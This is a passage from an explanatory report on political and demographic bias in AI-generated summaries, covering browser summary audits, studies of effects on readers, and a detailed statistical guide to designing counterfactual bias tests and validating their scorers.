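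Even for single articles, the results don't all agree. *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* found a liberal bias in several models, which was especially strong on gun control and healthcare. In the browser audit, however, guns were among the topics on which summaries moved furthest to the right. The browsers softened 36% of left-leaning articles about guns and 28% of right-leaning ones. Summaries that generally drift to the centre can still lean one way on particular issues, and the direction may vary with the model and the scorer.

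### Neutral or faithful?

A summary that removes the slant from a partisan article may be more neutral than its source but less faithful to its author. Suppose that a columnist praises Eastbrook council for closing the two day centres. A program could summarise the column in three ways:

- Eastbrook council acted responsibly when it closed two day centres.
- The columnist argues that Eastbrook council acted responsibly when it closed two day centres.
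- The column discusses whether Eastbrook council was right to close two day centres.

The first version states the columnist's opinion as fact, the second attributes it to the columnist, and the third leaves it unclear which side the columnist took. In the browser audit, GPT-5.2 was instructed to ignore views that a text only describes, so it should rate both the second and third versions as neutral. The audit's softening rates therefore include both summaries that properly attribute an opinion and summaries that conceal it.

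Both kinds seem to occur. In one case that Xia and colleagues describe, Comet wrote that an article "argues that" blaming Trump for something is misleading. Edge wrote that the article discusses whether he is responsible, but also mentioned its argument that a critic had oversimplified the facts. Comet's summary is more faithful because it states the author's conclusion. Attributing an opinion column's claims to the column, as Comet did, largely removes the conflict between neutrality and fidelity.

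News reports are harder to summarize fairly because their slant often lies in the choice of words and facts rather than in an argument that a summary can attribute to someone. Replacing a loaded word with a plain one may lose nothing the reader needs, but Xia and colleagues point out that a journalist's tone can convey an event's urgency or importance and reveal the journalist's bias. Someone who reads only a calm summary of a partisan report may trust the report more than if they had read it.

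The browsers also changed the emotional tone. They reduced anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it and introduced it into only 2% of those that didn't. They reduced fear in 21% of articles but introduced it into 12%, mostly because the summary stated a threat or criticism bluntly and dropped the context around it. For example, an MSNBC article took 20 paragraphs to examine a proposal to send Americans "dividend" cheques from government savings, with detailed sums and quotations from both sides. The summaries opened by saying the cheques would almost certainly never come.

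Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *P³SUM*, argue that a summary should keep the author's perspective rather than neutralise it. They used a classifier to label 500 news articles, and six models' summaries of them, as left, centre or right. More than half of the summaries had a different label from their article, compared with about 15% in the browser audit.

Much of that difference may again come from the classifier. Liu, Feng and colleagues also tested reference summaries written by people, and the political label changed between article and summary for 57% of those in CNN/Daily Mail and 61% of those in XSum. In XSum, where the references are the opening sentences of BBC reports, 38% moved from left to right. The classifier probably gives short, plain sentences a right-wing label, since it is implausible that more than a third of the BBC's opening sentences reverse the politics of the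 reports that follow.

Their remedy, P3Sum, is a diffusion model. It starts with random numbers and refines the whole summary over 1,000 steps, instead of writing word by word. At each step, the classifier checks the draft's political label, and the program nudges the draft towards the article's label $y$:

$$S'=S+\lambda\nabla_S f(y\mid S).$$

Here $S$ is the draft represented as numbers, $f$ is the classifier's score for the label, the gradient $\nabla_S f$ gives the direction of the nudge, and $\lambda$ controls its size.

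P3Sum kept the article's political label in about 55% of summaries on each of three news collections, compared with 54%, 49% and 53% for the best competing systems. The improvement is small on two of the three collections. It is also probably overstated, because the same classifier steered the summaries and scored them, and a summary can receive the right label without preserving what the author meant. P3Sum also scored five ROUGE-1 points below the best competitor on CNN/Daily Mail.

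Another approach is to keep the journalist's morally charged words in the summary. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) presents a method for this, and reports that it preserves those words better than existing methods do without lowering overall quality. Such summaries would be much more useful to a reader who wants to know how an outlet covered a story than to one who only wants the facts, and a click on "summarise" doesn't show which the user wants.

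### Effects on readers

Xia and colleagues did not test how the summaries affect readers. The most direct evidence that a change of tone can influence people's choices comes from a study of shopping. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that language models changed a text's sentiment in 26% of cases, and that people were more willing to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself.

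The experiment had 70 participants and covered products such as headsets and radios, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The paper and the university both call this "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, which means that people who read summaries were 62% more likely to say they would buy.

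The effect is large partly because the researchers chose summaries that drastically changed the framing, for instance from negative to positive. Such reversals are rare. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), reports how often four models produced them. GPT-4o-mini labelled the sentiment of each source text and summary as positive, neutral or negative. Sentiment switched between positive and negative in 1.6% to 4% of the summaries of Amazon reviews and in under 1% of the summaries of CNN and NPR news interviews. The most common change in the interviews was from negative to neutral (9% to 13% of summaries), which is consistent with the browser audit, although 7% to 9% went from neutral to negative. The shopping experiment doesn't show whether these smaller changes affect anyone.

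In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested readers' reactions to rewritten news articles rather than summaries. A language model gave each article either neutral or extreme sentiment and either balanced or one-sided framing. About 180 Americans each read one of the four resulting versions, and another 45 read an original article. Slides from the University of Delaware Sensify Lab (2026) report that extreme sentiment made readers perceive more bias, while one-sided framing had little effect. Telling readers that a language model had been involved made the articles seem slightly more trustworthy.

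The experiment had about 45 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a small effect of framing. But if readers notice strong language more readily than missing arguments, they may find it harder to recognise bias in a calm summary that leaves out one side than in an angry one. Scores based on emotive words also miss such omissions. To find out whether browser summaries change political views, researchers would need to randomly assign people to read either the articles or their summaries for several weeks, then measure what they learned and believed.

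## How to build a test for bias in summaries

Some tests of bias are counterfactual, while others, such as the browser audit by Xia and colleagues, compare the unaltered source text with its summary. The table compares nine designs.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | Source texts | Scorer | Can detect | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladhak and colleagues | A person's name | Stated nationality and the rest of the text | Wikipedia biographies | Search for the nationality linked to the new name | Associative bias that contradicts the text | Guesses about people whose nationality the text omits |
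| Steen and Markert | First names, pronouns and titles | Everything else in the report | Newswire articles | Name matching, word lists and text similarity | Bias in who appears and who is invented | Facts left out about people who do appear |
| Rickman | A person's gender | Needs and circumstances | Social care records | Sentiment classifiers and word counts | Differences in health terms and wording | Effects on care decisions |
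| AI Forensics | Ethnicity, in its news stories | The rest of the story | Invented stories and scenarios, BBC headlines | Whether a summary keeps a label or resolves an ambiguity | Inclusion bias and stereotyped guesses | How common the errors are in real messages |
| Zhou and Tan | A politician's name | The rest of the article | Online news | Counts of names, titles and "administration" | Different treatment of two politicians | Whether party is the cause |
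| Lee and colleagues | The summariser | The event and a neutral reference | Left, centre and right reports | List of emotive words | Loaded wording | Omissions and the direction of a slant |
| Gupta and colleagues | The training method | The test texts | Biographies and political reports | Wrong nationalities and emotive words | Whether training lowers either score | Whether the summaries just say less |
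| *When Bigger Isn't Better* | Model, prompt and article order | The set of articles | News from left, centre and right outlets | Classifiers and name matching | Differences between models | Whether a label reflects the summary or the classifier |
| Xia and colleagues | The browser | The article | American political news | GPT-5.2 | Slant that a summary adds or removes | Whether a neutral summary hides the author's opinion |

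Swapping a detail in the source text, such as a person's gender or nationality, gives better evidence of what causes the bias, but it works only if the text still makes sense afterwards. Comparing a summary with its source works for any text, but the result depends heavily on the scorer. Someone who can do both should use swaps to find the cause and unaltered texts to measure how often the bias occurs.

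### Defining the bias

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a program omits women's diagnoses more often than men's, as it may have done with Margaret Dunn's Parkinson's disease in the Eastbrook example. The word "bias" is too vague for this. In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), which Steen and Markert cite, Blodgett and colleagues complained that researchers often use the word without a clear definition. They surveyed 146 papers and found that many were vague about what harm they were studying and who suffered it. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett and other colleagues examined four benchmarks built from contrasting sentences, including WinoBias and the Winogender schemas, and found that such benchmarks often don't clearly state what they measure.

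Zhou and Tan deliberately do not define an ideal summary. Their test can show that a name affects a summary, but not which of two summaries a developer should correct.

For the Eastbrook test, the standard could be that a diagnosis is equally likely to appear in the summary whether the patient is a man or a woman. The tester should also decide on the smallest gap worth finding, say three percentage points, and choose one main measure before looking at any summaries. With ten independent measures, a fair program has a 40% chance of showing a "significant" gap on at least one.

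### Choosing the source texts

The test texts should resemble those the program will summarise in use. Mekky and colleagues criticise existing bias tests for ignoring how people use the models, and their results suggest that fairness in one use is a poor guide to fairness in another. Of their eight models, Llama 3.2 3B had the best score on news summaries and the worst on a set of clinical questions. These two tests differ in task as well as subject, but a good result on news can't replace a test on care records.

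Invented texts are easier to control, but their wording can affect the result. *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (Barriere and Cifuentes, 2024) cites earlier evidence that changing the template sentences in a bias test can change its conclusion. The study altered real tweets instead. A tester who needs templates should write each one in several ways and check that the result holds across all versions.

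### Making the variants

If the program drops Margaret Dunn's diagnosis, four versions of the Eastbrook report can show how much of the omission is due to her gender, the disease and where the diagnosis appears in the report. The percentages here, which are invented, show how often the program keeps each diagnosis.

| First person | Second person | First diagnosis kept | Second diagnosis kept |
|---|---|---|---|
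| Man, heart failure | Woman, Parkinson's | 80% | 40% |
| Woman, heart failure | Man, Parkinson's | 76% | 44% |
| Woman, Parkinson's | Man, heart failure | 70% | 50% |
| Man, Parkinson's | Woman, heart failure | 74% | 46% |

In the original version, the program keeps the man's diagnosis 80% of the time and the woman's 40%. Across all four versions, it keeps men's diagnoses 62% of the time and women's 58%, so gender explains only four points of the 40-point gap. Position explains 30 points (75% against 45%) and the disease explains six (63% against 57%). The first two versions alone would give the same gender gap, but a tester couldn't use them to separate the effect of position from that of disease.

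Software that exchanges names has to recognise every form of each name. Zhou and Tan matched "Joe Biden", "Joseph Biden" and "Joseph R. Biden", among others, with forms of Trump's name. Pronouns can be harder, because "her" becomes "his" in "her diagnosis" but "him" in "the doctor saw her".

Readers who don't know which texts are the originals should then look for versions that sound odd or have become false. Swapping Trump and Biden, for example, had this effect on many articles. The tester should report how many texts failed this check, because the remaining texts may be unusual. Rickman, for instance, left out records that mentioned domestic violence, which may be among those where gender matters most.

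Swapping the names in a text can itself change a model's output, whatever nationality the new names suggest. Barriere and Cifuentes took 8,891 English tweets and replaced the names of people in them with common names from different countries, making 50 versions of each tweet per country. A sentiment classifier labelled 5.4% more tweets negative with British names than with the original ones, and 7.9% more with Indian names. Negative labels increased for every country listed, which Barriere and Cifuentes attributed to names that didn't quite fit the tweets. Comparing rewritten texts with one another is therefore safer than comparing them with the originals. When the rewritten tweets are compared, Indian names produced only about 2.4% more negative labels than British ones.

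### Names as markers

A tester who uses names to signal race, gender or nationality assumes that the model associates each name with the intended group, and that nothing else about the name affects the summary. Both assumptions can be wrong. Names also suggest age, class and religion, and some are much more common than others. In the tweets, the sentiment classifier tended to give slightly more positive scores to versions that its underlying language model rated as more probable, so a name could lower a score just because it is rare.

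Some names don't signal the intended group. Barriere and Cifuentes point out that Claude can be a man's or a woman's name, and that a man can have the surname Jane. Pawar and colleagues describe names as markers of cultural heritage and personal history, which may have little to do with a person's nationality. To test for racial bias, Steen and Markert changed both first names and surnames because both carry information about race, but their list of names was too short for some of the articles.

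Before running the test, the tester can ask people which group each name suggests, keep the names on which they agree, and choose names that are similarly common across groups. This makes the signal clearer but narrows the conclusion. A test with distinctively Black names shows how a program treats people with those names, but not necessarily how it treats the many Black people with other names.

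The number of names also limits the precision of the test. Suppose that individual names within a group differ in their effect on the error rate, with a standard deviation of four points. With five names per group, the gap between two groups has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of

$$4\times\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{5}}\approx2.5\text{ points}$$

from the choice of names alone. Adding more articles can't reduce it, but using 20 names per group halves it.

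### Generating the summaries

The tester needs several summaries of each version. Steen and Markert picked one of ten prompts at random for each Llama-2 summary, so that their results would not depend on a single wording. Someone testing a finished product should use its summary button instead of writing prompts.

Xia and colleagues started a new conversation for every article so that earlier articles could not influence the summary. They also used only articles that all three browsers had summarised, which made the comparison fairer. But a tester who discards failures should count them by group, because a program that more often refuses to summarise texts about one group is treating that group differently. Testers should also record the date and software version, since companies change their models without notice.

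*When Bigger Isn't Better* also recommends checking that the summaries are any good before measuring their fairness. A program that writes the same useless sentence about everybody would pass most counterfactual tests.

### Checking the scorer

To find missing diagnoses, a tester could search each summary for the words "heart failure". This would wrongly count "a weak heart" as an omission. A language model can recognise the paraphrase, but it may have biases of its own.

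Running the scorer on the source texts, as Rickman did, is an easy way to find such biases. The tweets show how badly a scorer can fail this check. With Moroccan names, an emotion classifier labelled 60% more tweets angry than with the original names, and 33% fewer optimistic. A hate speech classifier labelled 23.5% more tweets hateful with British names, but only 2% more with Moroccan ones. If both classifiers scored the summaries of a fair program, the first could make it look biased against Moroccans and the second against the British.

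The next step is to check the scorer against human labels. In the browser audit, GPT-5.2 and the other scorers agreed with people on 74% to 99% of texts, with the lowest agreement for fear and the highest for clickbait. The sample was 25 articles and their 75 summaries. An accuracy of 74% on 100 independent texts has a margin of error of about nine points, but these texts cover the same 25 stories and are not independent, so the real margin is probably wider.

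Scoring errors also distort comparisons. Let $t$ be the true share of biased summaries, $s$ the share of those that the scorer catches, and $f$ the share of fair summaries that it wrongly flags. The share it reports is

$$r=st+f(1-t).$$

Suppose a scorer flags 90% of biased summaries ($s$) and wrongly flags 5% of unbiased ones ($f$). If a tenth of the summaries are biased, the scorer reports a rate of 13.5%. A remedy that halves the true rate lowers the reported rate only to 9.25%, so it looks less effective than it is. A scorer that makes more mistakes about one group can also make a fair program appear biased. For example, if it wrongly flags a missing diagnosis in 5% of complete summaries about men and 8% of those about women, it can show a false gap of up to three points. The tester should therefore compare the scorer with human labels separately for each group.

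A language model that grades political slant needs the same test. The tester can swap the party names in a summary and check whether the grade changes more than it does when the model grades the same text twice. A second grading model from another company is also useful, since Anthropic found that its own model and GPT-5 could disagree about which answers were even-handed.

### Planting a bias

If a test finds no bias, it may be because the test can't detect any. Steen and Markert ruled this out by telling a model to focus on women, which produced a bias that their test detected. But that bias was enormous, so the result doesn't show whether the test would detect a small one.

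For a more demanding check, the tester can take summaries from a program that seems fair, delete the diagnosis from a random 3% of those about women, and run the whole analysis. Repeating this a thousand times, with a new random selection each time, shows how often the test detects a bias of that size. If it does so only 300 times, a result of "no bias found" is weak evidence that no such bias exists.

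A test with no planted bias is equally useful. The tester summarises the same version of each text twice, labels one set of summaries "men" and the other "women", and compares the two sets. With a 5% threshold, about one comparison in 20 should appear significant. If many more do, something is wrong with the statistics.

Planting biases in summaries can also show which kinds a scorer misses. For political slant, the tester could delete one party's argument from a balanced summary and see whether the score gets worse.

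### How many summaries?

For an error rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent summaries, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Ladhak and colleagues used 400 summaries for each pair of countries. With that many, an error rate of 2% has a margin of about 1.4 points, and a rate of 30% has a margin of about 4.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many summaries. The formula fails when there are no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. A program that makes no errors in 400 summaries could still have a true rate of about $3/400$, or 0.75%.

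Comparing two groups takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $\delta$, a test needs roughly

$$n=2p(1-p)\left(\frac{2.8}{\delta}\right)^2$$

independent summaries per group. If the program keeps about 60% of diagnoses, that means about 380 per group for a gap of ten points, but 4,200 for a gap of three.

### Repeated summaries and pairs

Ten summaries of the same story are not ten independent observations, because a program that keeps a detail once is likely to keep it again. AI Forensics had 200 stories with ten summaries of each version, which kept the ethnicity of 53% of white people and 64% of Black people. If all 2,000 summaries of each kind were independent, this gap would be 7.1 standard errors. If the ten summaries of a story were always identical, there would really be only 200 observations of each kind, and the gap would be

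$$\frac{0.64-0.53}{\sqrt{\frac{0.64\times0.36}{200}+\frac{0.53\times0.47}{200}}}\approx2.2$$

standard errors. By convention, a gap of about two is just enough to count as significant.

The effective sample size lies between the number of stories and the total number of summaries. With $m$ summaries of each story and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, it equals the total number of summaries divided by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With ten summaries per story, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce 2,000 summaries to an effective sample of about 364, and the gap would be 3.0 standard errors.

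Steen and Markert recalculated their scores many times on random samples of their data, drawing either new sets of names for the same articles or new sets of articles. One version of PEGASUS had a hallucination score of 0.38. The score ranged from 0.35 to 0.40 when only the names varied, but from 0.14 to 0.50 when the articles varied, so using twenty versions of each article had made it look far more precise than it was.

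None of these calculations uses the fact that each story appears in both versions. Some stories make a person's ethnicity central, so summaries keep it whatever it is, and these stories add noise to an unpaired comparison. A paired test removes that noise by counting only the stories where the two summaries differ. Here is an invented result for 200 stories with one summary of each version:

| | Black version keeps ethnicity | Black version drops it |
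|---|---|---|
| White version keeps ethnicity | 96 | 10 |
| White version drops it | 32 | 62 |

The totals are still 53% and 64%, but the versions differ in only 42 stories, and 32 of those go the same way. McNemar's test, which Xia and colleagues used for their yes-or-no measures, divides the difference between those two counts by the square root of their sum:

$$\frac{32-10}{\sqrt{32+10}}\approx3.4.$$

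If the two versions of a story were no more alike than two unrelated stories, the counts would be about 60 and 38, and the result would fall back to 2.2.

With ten summaries of each version, the tester can subtract one version's percentage from the other's for each story, then average the 200 differences. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by $\sqrt{200}$. If the standard deviation is 40 points, the standard error is 2.8 points, and an 11-point gap is 3.9 standard errors.

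Extra summaries make each story's difference more precise, but extra stories usually help more. Suppose the true difference varies between stories with a variance of 0.04, and the randomness of a single pair of summaries adds 0.40. With $n$ stories and $m$ summaries of each version, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04+0.40/m}{n}}.$$

That is 4.7 points for 200 stories with one summary of each version, and 2.0 points with ten summaries of each. Generating the same number of summaries from 2,000 stories, with one summary of each version, would reduce it to 1.5 points.

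### Testing hundreds of words

A tester who compares how often 500 words appear in summaries about men and in summaries about women should expect about 25 of them to pass the 5% threshold by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each word needs a p-value below 0.0001. It prevents most false alarms but misses many real differences.

Rickman used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the words it selects. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

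$$p_{(k)}\leq\frac{k}{500}\times0.05,$$

where $k$ is its rank. That word and all those ranked above it count as significant. The twentieth word, for instance, needs a p-value of at most 0.002.

In Gemma's summaries, "unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women. If every use were independent, that difference would be 3.8 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.00014. With 500 words tested, that p-value would narrowly miss the Bonferroni threshold but easily meet the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold if it were the twentieth smallest. However, each record was summarized six times, and if that repetition tripled the variance, the difference would shrink to 2.2 standard errors and meet neither threshold. Rickman therefore also required a significant result from a regression that accounted for which record each summary came from, and used a version that allows for extra variation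 when the counts were unusually uneven.

For a handful of measures, Holm's method is enough. Xia and colleagues applied it to groups of related measures, such as slant and the two measures of stance towards the parties. With three measures, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0167, the next 0.025 and the largest 0.05, and testing stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

Combining all the measures into one score avoids the problem of multiple tests but creates others. Mekky and colleagues report that weighting medicine more heavily than news changes the ranking of models substantially. In their table, it cuts Claude 4's lead over the second-placed model from 16 points to two. But the table's unweighted totals are not the averages of the 12 scores beside them. Claude 4's total is given as 76, while its scores average 61. With simple averages, the weighting only swaps two pairs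 of neighbouring models in the ranking and cuts Claude 4's lead from about four points to two. Publishing the separate scores, as Mekky and colleagues did, lets readers check the totals and the effect of the weights.

### Beyond English and American politics

All nine designs use English texts, and those that measure political bias focus on American politics. Some would be hard to transfer to other languages. Finnish has one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so a test based on ambiguous pronouns couldn't reveal gender bias in Finnish. In French, adjectives and many job titles change with gender, so swapping a person's gender means changing far more of the text, with more chances to make mistakes.

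A left-right scale suits a country with two large parties better than one where a party may favour both high welfare spending and strict immigration limits. Zhou and Tan acknowledge that political bias may vary between countries and some of their measures are specific to English and American politics. Their count of the word "administration", for example, would be of little use in Britain, where people usually say "the government".

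A scorer built for English can also go wrong in another language. When Barriere and Cifuentes machine-translated tweets into Basque and Maori, the hate speech classifier was more likely to label a tweet hateful the less probable its wording was under the classifier's language model. The correlation was 0.23 for Basque and 0.22 for Maori, compared with 0.03 for English. A tester working in another language therefore needs to check the scorer against human labels in that language, even if it passed every check in English.
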